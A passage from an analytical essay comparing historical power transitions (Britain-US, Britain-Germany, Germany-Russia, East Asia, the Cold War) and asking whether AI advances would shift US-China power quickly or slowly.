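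The convergence came before the concessions, which fits her argument, but the evidence that it caused them is weaker. *Beyond Theoretical Determinism* faults her for not using British archives, or the work of historians who have, to show that shared values decided policy. The letter shows what many politicians wanted, but Salisbury may have had other reasons to settle. In the 2012 roundtable, Stacie Goddard makes the same criticism of Kupchan, who regards cultural similarity as necessary for lasting peace. She thinks that Britain yielded because it could not hold the Western Hemisphere, and that talk of an "Anglo-Saxon" bond merely helped to justify this to the public.

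Germany gives the cultural explanation some support, depending on which features one compares. In *The Shadow of the Past*, Christopher Layne, a professor of international affairs at Texas A&M University, emphasizes political values. He describes how British leaders objected to Germany's deference to authority, military culture and powerful state, and attributed its commercial success to unfair tariffs, cartels and subsidies. He thinks this dislike convinced them that Germany was permanently hostile. But Layne also repeats the historian Zara Steiner's observation that the two countries had related royal families, similar cultures and religions, and close economic ties. The Doughboy Foundation's *Comity, Rivalry, and the Real Drivers of War* even describes the First World War as a fight among liberal states with similar societies. If Germany counts as similar, then similarity did not keep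 the peace. A critic of classifying Germany as different can reasonably ask who decided which features mattered, and whether they decided after the war had begun.

Britain's other agreements are a fairer test of whether accommodation required shared values. Britain allied with Japan in 1902, settled its main colonial disputes with France in 1904 and reached an agreement with Russia, an autocracy, in 1907. Shared values were plainly not necessary for accommodation, but they may have mattered more for whether good relations lasted. Britain's alliance with Japan ended after two decades, while its friendship with America lasted, and Kupchan attributes part of this difference to a sense of racial and cultural distance. Goddard suggests that American hostility to Japan, which Britain had to take into account, was another cause.

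Rock (1989), in *Why Peace Breaks Out*, compared four linked relationships among the United States, Britain, Germany and France between 1895 and 1914. Because all four fall in the same two decades, military technology and the number of great powers cannot explain why they turned out differently. Rock contends that relative power alone does not determine whether countries are at peace. Britain's choices support this claim, since it conciliated the stronger of its two challengers. But they do not show that culture explains the difference, because the two challengers also differed in location and aims.

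### The naval race with Germany

Kaiser Wilhelm II, who dismissed his cautious chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, in 1890, wanted Germany to become a world power. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz gave him a programme for a battle fleet to rival Britain's. The Germans hoped that a strong fleet would make the British respect them and value their friendship. According to the historian Margaret MacMillan, quoted by the Belfer Center, it instead led Britain to outbuild Germany and move closer to France and Russia.

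Britain had reason to fear Germany. It depended on imports by sea, and the German fleet was based just across the North Sea. If Germany also defeated its neighbours on land, it could control the coast opposite Britain. The American fleet, by contrast, could grow a great deal before it threatened British ports.

Layne thinks the contest was as much about status as security. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg said that a great power needed a strong fleet not only to protect its trade but "for the general purpose of her greatness". Layne argues that status is hard to bargain over because one country can usually rise in rank only if another falls. His argument helps explain why peace was hard to keep even though, as Steiner noticed, Britain and Germany had no serious territorial dispute. The Americans wanted particular things that Britain could concede, such as a canal or a boundary. Germany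 had no comparable list of demands, so it was much less clear what would satisfy it. But a desire for status cannot be the whole explanation, since the United States also wanted to be a great naval power and Britain put up with it.

British officials debated whether to accommodate Germany. In January 1907 Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office argued that Germany ultimately meant to break up the British Empire and take its place, and that concessions would only lead it to demand more. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the office's senior official, replied that Germany was a latecomer with understandable ambitions and that nobody could hold down a great and growing nation. He wrote that the empire must look to the Germans like a "huge giant sprawling over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes", which screamed whenever anyone came near. Crowe's view prevailed, and Layne considers this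 a serious mistake that the United States is now repeating with China.

The naval race is hard to blame for the war because it ended two years before the war began. Layne himself points out that Germany had given up by 1912 because it could not afford to keep pace. Britain had kept its lead at sea. A ruling power that feared being overtaken should have been most likely to attack while the outcome was in doubt, but Britain did not. The rivalry had a slower effect. It pushed Britain towards France and Russia, which made Britain likely to join a continental war on their side.

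A more generous British policy might not have prevented that war, because Germany's most urgent fear by 1914 was Russia. Colonies in Africa or British recognition of Germany's rank would not have slowed the growth of the Russian army. A firm British promise to stay neutral might even have encouraged Germany to attack. If Sanderson had won the argument, the result could have been a European war without Britain.

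### Germany's deadline of 1917

By around 1910 Russia had recovered from its defeat by Japan and the revolutionary unrest that followed. In 1913 it announced a "grand program" to expand its army. Observers expected the Russian army to outnumber Germany's by three to one in 1917.

Russia's railways worried Germany at least as much. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, and planned to beat France quickly before turning east, which relied on Russia taking six weeks to mobilize. France was financing railways that would cut this to two weeks, so the Germans would have to face the Russian army while most of their own troops were still in France. The railways therefore threatened to make Germany's only war plan useless, whereas a larger Russian army would have reduced its chance of winning by degrees.

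Many German political and military leaders therefore favoured a preventive war while they thought they could still win. When Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia for the assassination of Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, Germany promised it unconditional support, the so-called blank cheque. Germany feared losing its only dependable ally and being helpless against Russia later. Once Germany moved to crush France as well, Britain saw a threat to the balance of power in Europe and joined the war.

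German leaders expected Russia to complete its military buildup by 1917. In the terms of the two-period example, they expected tolerable odds in an immediate war and very bad odds in one fought a few years later. Britain faced no such date with the United States. Selborne said the Americans could "gradually" build a navy larger than Britain's if they chose to pay for it.

Several scholars doubt that this is enough to explain the war. Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, points out that all the great powers on the continent considered 1914 a favourable year to fight, and argues that this paradox shows the limits of the bargaining theory of war. This is a strong point, because if Germany's chance of winning was about to fall, Russia's was about to rise, and Russia ought to have wanted to wait. At least one of them must have been wrong about the military balance, or they were worried about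 something else, such as whether their allies would still stand by them in a few years. An article on the political science site Good Authority emphasizes that the powers all made the same mistake. They planned to attack at once because they thought attack was the best defence, when each would have done better to stay on the defensive. Each power's preparations frightened the others and made preventive war look like a way out.

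In work reviewed by H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany fought a preventive war but finds similar thinking among Russian and French leaders. He concludes that the preventive motive does not make Germany mainly responsible for the war. A writer in Military Strategy Magazine gives less weight to fear of falling behind and attributes the arms race to the great powers' habit of using military strength to intimidate one another.

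The German decision probably combined intimidation and fear, as Fearon's account of the July crisis suggests. A government that expects to be safe in three years can back down when a bluff fails, but German leaders did not expect to be safe by then, so they thought they could not back down.

The power shift that did most to cause the war in 1914 was Russia's growth relative to Germany, which changes what a comparison of Britain's two challengers can show. Neither Britain nor Germany went to war because Germany was about to overtake Britain. Their rivalry helped to determine who would fight on which side.

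### A regional concession or a change of world leader?

Schake and Kupchan describe the American case as the only peaceful transition of its kind on record. By 1903, however, Britain had given up only the Western Hemisphere. It still had the world's largest navy and empire, and London was still the centre of world finance. In *Bow to the Hegemon*, an interview with Schake, Nelson describes a gradual transition that lasted until the end of the Second World War.

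The First World War sped up the shift in power from Britain to the United States. Britain came to depend on American loans and supplies, and a government study concluded that President Woodrow Wilson could force Britain to give in. After the war, according to Schake, British officials worried that the American navy could become a greater threat than Germany's had been. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the United States made Britain accept a fleet no larger than the American one and give up its alliance with Japan. The Royal Navy was then as large as all other navies combined, but the Americans had threatened an arms race that Britain could not afford.

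Schake dates the fading of the sense of sameness to about 1920, so the conference tested whether the peace could survive without it. The peace did survive. Britain was in debt and tired of war, and the United States asked for equality instead of submission. A sense of sameness may have helped Britain make its early concessions, but material weakness seems to explain the larger one it made later.

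The United States became the leading world power only in 1945, after a second war had used up much of Britain's remaining wealth. Britain and the United States never fought each other during these seventy years, which is an achievement. But the transfer of leadership depended on two wars against Germany, and nobody knows how Britain would have responded if the Americans had tried to take its place in peacetime. Schake adds that the outcome disappointed Britain, because the United States used its new position to spread its own political principles, which hastened the end of the British Empire.

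She thinks the peaceful outcome was very unlikely because it depended on domestic change in both countries at the right time, alliances forming in Europe, new military technology, the crises that happened to arise and the shortage of other democracies. She infers that future transitions will probably not be peaceful. But a single case cannot show how unlikely its outcome was, and some of these conditions matter more than others. Britain's early regional concession is the better guide to accommodation, because no world war forced Britain to make it.

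### Features to look for in other cases

The three rivalries suggest questions to ask about other power shifts. In the table, "declining state" means Britain in the first two rivalries and Germany in the third.

| Question | Britain and the United States, to 1903 | Britain and Germany | Germany and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rising state threaten the declining state's homeland? | No, though it threatened Canada | Yes, across the North Sea | Yes, across a land border |
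| Does it want specific things that the declining state can safely give up? | Yes: arbitration, a canal, a border | Not clearly; it wanted a great fleet and equal rank | Not clearly; Germany feared Russia's growth itself |
| Does the declining state have a more urgent rival? | Yes | No | No; France was Russia's ally |
| Does it expect to win a war now but lose one later? | Perhaps in 1896; by 1904 it expected to lose at once | No; it was keeping its lead at sea | Many leaders did, with 1917 as the date |
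| Would victory stop the rising state's growth? | No, once the Civil War was over | Possibly | German leaders hoped so |
| Do the two see their political systems as alike? | Increasingly | Less and less | Both were monarchies, which did not prevent war |

Britain stayed at peace with the United States mainly because it could lose its position in one region and remain safe at home. It also mattered that no war Britain could win would have solved the problem, and that Britain could meet American demands one at a time. Similar politics probably made the concessions easier, but Britain also settled disputes with countries quite unlike itself. An AI-driven shift in power might be harder to confine to one region, because a state that gained better cyber weapons or faster military research could use them against a rival's homeland from any distance.

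## Other peaceful shifts: Iberia, East Asia and the world since 1945

Apart from Britain's accommodation of the United States, Allison's peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Germany in Europe after 1990. Some scholars add the centuries in which China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan seldom fought one another. All of these cases show that rivals or unequal neighbours can avoid war, but fewer show one state peacefully overtaking another.

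### Portugal and Spain

Portugal led Europe in Atlantic exploration for most of the fifteenth century. It fought Castile, the largest Spanish kingdom, from 1475 to 1479, and the treaty that ended the war reserved the African coast south of the Canary Islands for the Portuguese. When Christopher Columbus returned from his first voyage in 1493, King John II of Portugal claimed the new lands under this treaty and prepared a fleet. Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain appealed to Pope Alexander VI, a Spaniard by birth, who gave them everything beyond a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde islands. John rejected the ruling and negotiated with Spain directly. At Tordesillas in June 1494, the two monarchies moved the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde islands.

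The pope's ruling therefore did not settle the quarrel, but papal authority helped the settlement last. The treaty asked the pope to confirm its terms and censure anyone who broke them, which was a serious threat to a Catholic monarch. Few rivals have an outside authority that both fear. The prize was also easy to divide, because Portugal mainly wanted the route to India around Africa and Spain wanted the lands Columbus had found. When they later quarrelled over the Spice Islands, on the far side of the globe, Spain sold its claim to Portugal for 350,000 ducats.

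Spain was at most drawing level with Portugal at sea in 1494. By 1580 Spain was far stronger, and Philip II invaded Portugal and took its crown. He was exploiting a disputed succession, and Portugal had not started a preventive war. But a list that records only the peace of 1494 leaves out a war fifteen years earlier and a conquest within a century.

### Ma and Kang on East Asia

Most of the cases behind power transition theory are European. In *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024), Ma and Kang ask what scholars would have concluded from about 1,500 years of East Asian history instead. In their count of how ruling dynasties ended, almost every regime change before the twentieth century began with rebellion or decay at home, and foreign conquest was rare. Kang told Chiusi (2024), in *Challenging Western Views*, that great powers tend to collapse from within rather than be destroyed by others.

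Ma and Kang attribute the peace between states to a "common conjecture", a shared understanding of each country's rank and the behaviour that goes with it. According to a passage quoted in Open Letters Review's *Beyond Power Transitions by Xinru Ma & David C. Kang*, two countries can have stable or unstable relations whatever their relative strength, depending on whether they accept the same ranking. Korea, for example, regularly sent tribute missions to the Chinese court, with elaborate ceremonies that acknowledged China's seniority, and in return expected China to let it govern itself. Ma and Kang think these expectations restored stability in the region after a dynasty fell or an invasion failed.

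The Mongol conquest of China, completed in 1279, looks like an exception. Kang said on the podcast ChinaTalk that the Song dynasty ruled about 50 million people, while the Mongols numbered perhaps a million. On his account, the Song lost because they were preoccupied with recovering sixteen northern prefectures that an earlier rival, the Liao, had taken. They even tried to ally with the Mongols to regain the land, and recognized too late that the Mongols were the greater threat.

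Ma and Kang make a similar argument about the fall of the Ming dynasty in the seventeenth century. While China was weak, Korea and Japan worried about whether the Manchus, a people from the northeast, had a legitimate claim to rule it, rather than scrambling for territory.

These findings about how dynasties fell don't show whether shifts in power led to war, which is the subject of power transition theory. A dynasty can fight several wars over shifts in power and still fall to a peasant revolt. Internal decay also weakens a state relative to its neighbours, so the test is whether the neighbours then attack. Korea and Japan did not attack the failing Ming, which supports Ma and Kang, but the Manchus, a rising power, did. They had been fighting the Ming since 1618, and the cost of that war helped cause the rebellions that brought down the dynasty in 1644. The Manchus then took over the country,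 so calling the collapse internal leaves out their part in it.

### Which wars to count

Kang's earlier work finds only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan from 1368 to 1841: China's occupation of Vietnam (1407–28) and Japan's invasion of Korea (1592–98). Hui (2023) objects in *‘Getting Asia right’* that this count leaves out other wars. Kang lists the Manchu conquest of China, two Manchu invasions of Korea and the conquest of Xinjiang, but excludes them from the count because one side was nomadic. He treats the Manchus as nomads when they invade Korea but as Chinese when they conquer Xinjiang. He also leaves out of his list a Chinese expedition to Vietnam in 1788, which the Vietnamese defeated.

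Adding the expedition of 1788 makes three wars in 474 years, or one every 158 years. Adding the Manchu conquest and both invasions of Korea makes six, or one every 79 years. Even that is a much better record than Europe's, where the great powers were almost constantly at war for the first half of the period that Lebow's figures cover. But the peace was limited to one side of China. Turchin's *Pax Sinica AD 1368–1841* reports that Kang, in an earlier book, counted more than 250 Chinese conflicts on the western and northern frontiers.

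Hui's second objection, in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective* (2017), is that Korea and Vietnam had peace with China because they could resist it. Their rulers performed deference without necessarily feeling it. In the early fifteenth century King T'aejong of Korea told his officials to serve the Ming with complete integrity, and also to strengthen their fortifications and store supplies. Vietnamese monarchs called themselves kings in letters to China and emperors at home. Successive Chinese dynasties invaded both countries, were defeated or suffered ruinous losses in winning, and then left them alone. The Ming annexed Vietnam in 1407, faced twenty years of rebellion and withdrew 86,000 troops. After that defeat, which came when the Ming were strong, China stopped regarding Vietnam as a lost province.

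The aftermath of that war suggests that force and ritual worked together. After winning, the rebel leader Le Loi promptly sent a tribute mission to Beijing, and the Ming accepted it. The fighting had decided who would govern Vietnam, and the tribute let a much larger power withdraw without admitting defeat, which made a settlement more attractive than another campaign. A shared ranking can help like this even if the junior partner does not believe in it.

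In *Thucydides Lives in Asia*, the British strategy scholar Patrick Porter (2022) gives a simpler reason for the long peace. He follows the political scientist Yuan-kang Wang in arguing that China was so much stronger than its neighbours that they had nobody to ally with against it. Kang largely accepts the premise. He told Chiusi that the smaller states had no realistic chance of overtaking China. The hosts of ChinaTalk objected that if nobody could overtake China, centuries of peace cannot show that overtaking is safe. They added that Japan attacked China once it had industrialized and could challenge it. Kang replied that Japan was trying to survive in a world run by Western empires, and that China remained larger in population and resources throughout. That may be a fair account of Japan's motives, but it rules out the only possible power transition in his record, so the record contains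 no peaceful one.

### The Imjin War

The Imjin War, which began when Japan invaded Korea in 1592, is the hardest case for both sides. Toyotomi Hideyoshi had just reunited Japan after about a century of civil war. He demanded passage through Korea to attack China, and invaded when the Koreans refused. By Kang's figures, Hideyoshi mobilized 300,000 troops and 700 ships, compared with 20,000 troops and 130 ships in the Spanish Armada four years earlier. The Koreans had seen the preparations but had not believed an invasion was coming. China sent an army, the Korean admiral Yi Sun-sin destroyed much of the Japanese fleet, and the Japanese went home after a second invasion also failed. Chinese troops then controlled Korea, but they left within about a year, although the Koreans wanted them to stay.

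Ma and Kang interpret the war as a dispute over rank. Kang says almost no record exists of Hideyoshi comparing his strength with China's, and that he may have wanted glory, or a campaign for loot that would keep his newly conquered lords busy abroad. Porter thinks a power shift caused the war, because Japan had united just as China was short of money and occupied with pirates and Mongol rebellions. China fought despite these troubles partly because Korea was a vital buffer and it feared for its long-term security.

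Porter better explains the war's timing, since Japan could not have invaded another country while it was divided. But Japan was still far weaker than China, and a careful ruler would have seen that, so Kang better explains the choice of target. Neither account fits Organski and Kugler's prediction that challengers attack around parity. The war shows that a power shift can lead to violence even when the rising state is not close to overtaking the leading one. Shared customs also did not restrain a ruler who rejected his place in them.

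### Rivals of equal strength in Asia

Hui points out that China did deal with equals, mostly on the frontier that Kang sets aside. From 198 BC the Han dynasty exchanged oaths and royal brides with the Xiongnu, a confederation on the northern steppe that had once surrounded the Han emperor in battle. Emperor Wu abandoned the arrangement once the Han had built up its strength, which is an example of the commitment problem. Hui cites a figure of 489,500 Xiongnu killed or captured by his armies between 133 and 91 BC.

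The treaty of 1005 between the Song and the Liao lasted better. The two rulers addressed each other as emperors, the Song paid the Liao silver and silk every year, and the countries stayed at peace for more than a century. Their relative strength changed little in that time. The peace ended in the 1120s, when a new power, the Jurchens, rose beyond the Liao and the Song joined them in attacking it. The Jurchens then turned on the Song and took northern China. Equality alone did not cause a war between the Song and the Liao, which counts against the simplest version of power transition theory, but a shift in power did end the peace.

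### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For four years the leading power had a weapon that its main rival lacked and was plainly trying to build. Bargaining theory would suggest using or threatening force before the rival caught up, and some people argued for doing so. General Leslie Groves, former head of the American bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a truly realistic country would destroy the ability to make such weapons in any state it did not trust. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. President Harry Truman never adopted such a policy. NSC-68, the American strategy paper of April 1950, considered a preventive war and rejected it.

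The main military reason was that the bomb could not yet win a war quickly. The United States had nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and thirteen a year later. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and kill up to 2.7 million people. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop its army from overrunning western Europe. The United States might have had to invade and occupy the Soviet Union to keep it from trying again. NSC-68 added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

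American leaders also had less reason to act at once because they did not know how little time they had before the Soviet Union built a bomb. As late as the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most probable date.

The two countries tried to solve the problem through negotiation. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and the United States would give up its bombs once the authority was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Under either plan, one side had to give up its advantage before it could be sure the other would comply, and the talks failed.

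This is the closest precedent for a state with a temporary lead in a decisive technology, and it ended without a war. That outcome is still compatible with Powell's theory. By his simplified test, if a war would destroy a third of what the two sides were competing for, a shift in power would have to exceed 50 percentage points to give a reason to fight. The Harmon committee's findings suggest that a war would have been very destructive and its result doubtful. The case doesn't show what Truman would have done with several hundred bombs and a reliable way of finding Soviet laboratories.

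### The Soviet rise and collapse

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly as many long-range nuclear weapons as the United States, but its economy never reached two-thirds the size of the American one. The Cold War therefore included a transition from monopoly to parity in nuclear arms, but not a transition in overall power.

"No war" is also a generous description. The superpowers armed opposing sides in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and came close to fighting over Berlin and Cuba. John F. Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. Porter thinks scholars should treat such rivalries as a distinct outcome of power shifts. A shift that does not cause a major war can still lead to a cold war, in which each side knowingly risks a major war to avoid losing ground.

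The Soviet decline of the 1980s was much steeper than anything Britain faced before 1914. Copeland's theory predicts that a dominant military power in that position will attack while it can. Instead, Mikhail Gorbachev cut the Soviet army, let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall in 1989 and accepted German reunification the next year. War against the United States would have been suicidal, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal protected the country from invasion however weak its economy became. Gorbachev also thought for several years that reform would reverse the decline, which gave him less reason to risk a war.

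American restraint explains less of the outcome. Joshua Shifrinson, in *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* (2018), argues that a rising state helps a declining one if it needs an ally against another state, and otherwise takes advantage of it. How hard it pushes depends on how well the declining state can still defend its position. The United States supported Britain after 1945 because it wanted help against the Soviet Union. It had no similar need for Soviet help in the 1980s. On Shifrinson's account, Washington moved cautiously while Soviet forces still held eastern Europe, and pressed much harder once that position had collapsed, above all by bringing a united Germany into NATO.

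The dispute over NATO illustrates the commitment problem. In February 1990 James Baker, the American secretary of state, told Gorbachev that NATO's jurisdiction would not move an inch to the east. Shifrinson argues in *Deal or No Deal?* (2016) that this was one of a series of informal assurances about eastern Europe as a whole. Other historians think Baker was talking only about East Germany. Neither government put a wider promise into a treaty, and in 1999 NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic.

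If the United States pulled ahead of China through AI, the late Cold War would be a better comparison than Athens and Sparta, because the leader would again be outgrowing a nuclear-armed rival. The Soviet case suggests that the declining side can choose to retreat but that the leader will probably exploit the retreat, and Chinese officials know that history well.

### Germany after 1990

German reunification added about 16 million people to what was already the largest economy in western Europe. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, opposed it, and President François Mitterrand of France was uneasy. Neither considered going to war. Britain and France had nuclear weapons and Germany had none, and American troops were stationed in Germany under NATO, to which all three countries belonged.

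In line with Fearon's model, Germany also reassured its neighbours by limiting what it could do with its new strength. In the treaty that settled reunification, it renounced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and agreed to keep no more than 370,000 troops. It gave up its currency for the euro a few years later. These commitments were credible partly because the United States remained to back them. Germany became the most influential state in the European Union, so this was a transition in economic and political leadership, but not in military power. It carried little risk of war for the reassurances to remove.

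Ma and Kang argue that a similar shift has already happened in East Asia, where China overtook Japan as the leading country and China's neighbours responded mainly with trade and diplomacy. Kang told Chiusi that military spending in most of the region had fallen below 2 percent of output and that much of Japan's announced increase was for show. China did overtake Japan, but Japan had an American security guarantee throughout, so it did not have to decide whether to face a stronger China alone.

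### Has great-power rivalry become less violent?

T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, and three co-authors think the peaceful record since 1945 reflects lasting changes. In *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026), they expect the rivalry between the United States and China to resemble a tug-of-war, with tariffs, export controls, contests over international institutions and perhaps proxy wars. They give three main reasons. Nuclear weapons would make a major war ruinous for both sides. Modern military technology favours defence, so neither side can count on a quick victory. And smaller countries now avoid binding themselves to one great power, which makes it harder to assemble the kind of rival alliances that fought earlier wars.

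Their forecast offers limited reassurance to a government deciding whether to risk a crisis. They do not rule out a large regional war, possibly over Taiwan, though they expect it to stop short of a full struggle for world leadership. They also warn that limited nuclear options and new dual-use technology could weaken deterrence.

The argument about defence is the weakest of the three. As He and colleagues note, European leaders misjudged the strength of defence before 1914. Defence deters war only if governments doubt they can win quickly, and Rovner finds that planners in both countries today hope to do so. The end of the Cold War, which the four authors offer as a peaceful precedent, is also a poor fit, because power shifted when one side collapsed, and no rising state had to displace a leader determined to stay on top.

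Luck could also explain much of the record. The great powers have avoided a major direct war for 73 years, since American and Chinese troops stopped fighting each other in Korea in 1953. If the risk had been 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through those years without such a war would have been 48 percent. At 2 percent a year it would have been 23 percent, and at 4 percent about 5 percent. The record is therefore hard to reconcile with an annual risk much above 4 percent, but it is compatible with a risk of 2 percent, which would mean a one-in-three chance of war over the next twenty years. Kennedy's estimate of the risk of war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis alone was higher than that.

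Apart from luck, nuclear weapons are the most plausible reason for the peace, but countries that have them have still fought each other. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, though the governments kept both conflicts limited. The effect of nuclear weapons is also hard to separate from that of other things that began around 1945, including American alliances, freer trade and the memory of two world wars. If nuclear deterrence is the main reason for the peace, then the peace depends on each side remaining sure that the other could retaliate, and advances in AI might weaken that certainty.

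### Transitions and other kinds of peace

The table sorts the cases by whether a rising state caught up with the leading one.

| Case | Did the rising state catch up? | Was war likely enough to test the peace? |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal and Spain, 1494 | Roughly, at sea | Yes, for about a year |
| China and its settled neighbours, 1368–1841 | No | Sometimes, and several wars did break out |
| Song and Liao after 1005 | Already about equal, with little change | Yes, they had just been at war |
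| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Only in having the bomb, at the end | Yes, some people proposed preventive war |
| United States and Soviet Union, to the 1970s | In nuclear arms only | Yes, repeatedly |
| Soviet collapse, 1985–91 | No, the leader pulled further ahead | Yes, in theory; neither side sought it |
| Britain, France and Germany after 1990 | Yes, in economic and political weight | Hardly |
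| Japan and China in this century | Yes, in the region | Somewhat, but Japan had American protection |

Germany and China most clearly overtook other states, and each did so while a stronger outside power protected the state that fell behind. The United States has no such protector. None of these cases shows a rising state peacefully displacing the world's leading power, so the Anglo-American case, with its two world wars, remains the only candidate.

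## Would AI move power quickly, slowly or not at all?

In most of the rivalries scholars compare, a challenger was outgrowing the leading state. AI could repeat that pattern, but it could also strengthen the state that is already ahead, or spread so widely that the balance of power hardly changes. If the United States used AI to pull further ahead, China would have reason to fear decline and so a motive for preventive war, while the United States would have that motive if China caught up. If both countries got similar systems within a few months of each other, neither would have much reason to fear decline, though both might still overrate their chances in a war.

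### The gap between American and Chinese models

Reports in 2026 have described the performance gap between American and Chinese AI models both as closing and as widening. In April, Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, estimated 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent and called it the lowest on record.

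By December, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026) was trying to explain why American models were ahead again, in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Are American Models Ahead Again?"). Qi cites a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28 percent less.

Much of this change comes from the test. Artificial Analysis revised its ranking at the end of October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that it keeps private. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one. Qi thinks the new version is better because it measures whether a model can do long and difficult work on its own. An easier test can make a gap look small because all the best models score near the top.

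Measuring the gap in months avoids some of this trouble. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In November, the technology journalist Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months. Nine months is well within Epoch AI's range, so the recent figures do not yet show a lasting change in either direction.

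A lead in models is also different from a lead in national power. How much work a country can get from AI depends on how many copies of a model it can run, which depends on its chips. *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?"), a 2025 article by Cai Cuihong (蔡翠红), a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, cites a Federal Reserve report that puts the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 percent and China's at about 14 percent. With equally good models, the United States could therefore run about five times as many copies as China.

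Other evidence suggests that AI capability spreads quickly. Anyone with enough chips can download and run an open-weight model, whose parameters its developer has published. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. A country that cannot build a leading model can still use one nearly as good.

Qi worries that the American lead may start to reinforce itself. Chinese developers have probably gained from distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic said in February that teams linked to three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 accounts. The companies have not confirmed the details, so outsiders cannot tell how much this helped them. While distillation was easy, Chinese developers could use each better American model to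 improve their own. American companies are now trying to prevent this, while using their own best models to develop the next ones. Qi does not think there is enough evidence yet to say that a permanent gap has opened.

China could stay the same number of months behind the United States and still fall further behind in capability. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a lag of seven months equals about 8 points. If American progress doubled in speed and China stayed seven months behind, the gap would be about 16 points. If China instead kept to the old pace, the gap would grow by 14 points every year.

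### How quickly a lead in AI becomes power

The case for a fast shift rests on the pace of AI research. Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year dates from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without this ability have improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early 2026, this length was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once one type of training took up a sizable share of spending on computing.

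An intelligence explosion would go well beyond these trends. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which AI agents take over AI research and compress many years of progress into months. There are early signs of this feedback. Qi reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because the company uses AI in its own research. Qi expects companies to automate more of this work, but training still takes chips and energy, and he adds that each new idea may bring a smaller gain than the last.

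Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments pay too much attention to the moment of invention. He argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, change the balance of power over decades as they spread through a whole economy, and that the country that uses them most widely gains the most, even if another country invented them. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but Ding attributes America's rise to the spread of machine tools through many industries and to the large number of ordinary engineers who could use them. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes how Ding applies this to AI, with the invention of a sufficiently advanced system as a sprint and its adoption across the economy as a marathon that begins where the sprint ends.

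Jackson, a researcher at RAND, adds that accidents could decide which country benefits most from AI in the long run. A country that adopts AI early may suffer security breaches, infrastructure failures and unrest over lost jobs. One that adopts it later but manages these risks better could gain more overall. In a 2026 survey of companies that already use AI, by the consultancy Deloitte, almost a quarter said they used AI agents at least moderately. Most of these companies therefore still make little or no use of the systems that could do an employee's work. Only one in five had mature rules for governing agents.

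In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why AI could spread slowly. Where mistakes are dangerous, organizations still rely mostly on simple, decades-old statistical models because they cannot easily predict how a complex one will fail. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis detection tool that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. In slides based on the same work, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

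This is good evidence about hospitals, but an intelligence explosion would not depend on them. A few companies could automate their own research even if the rest of the economy hardly changed. Cyber operations might come next, since an agency can use better software immediately. Drones and missiles would take longer because someone has to build them, and a large change in economic output would probably take longest.

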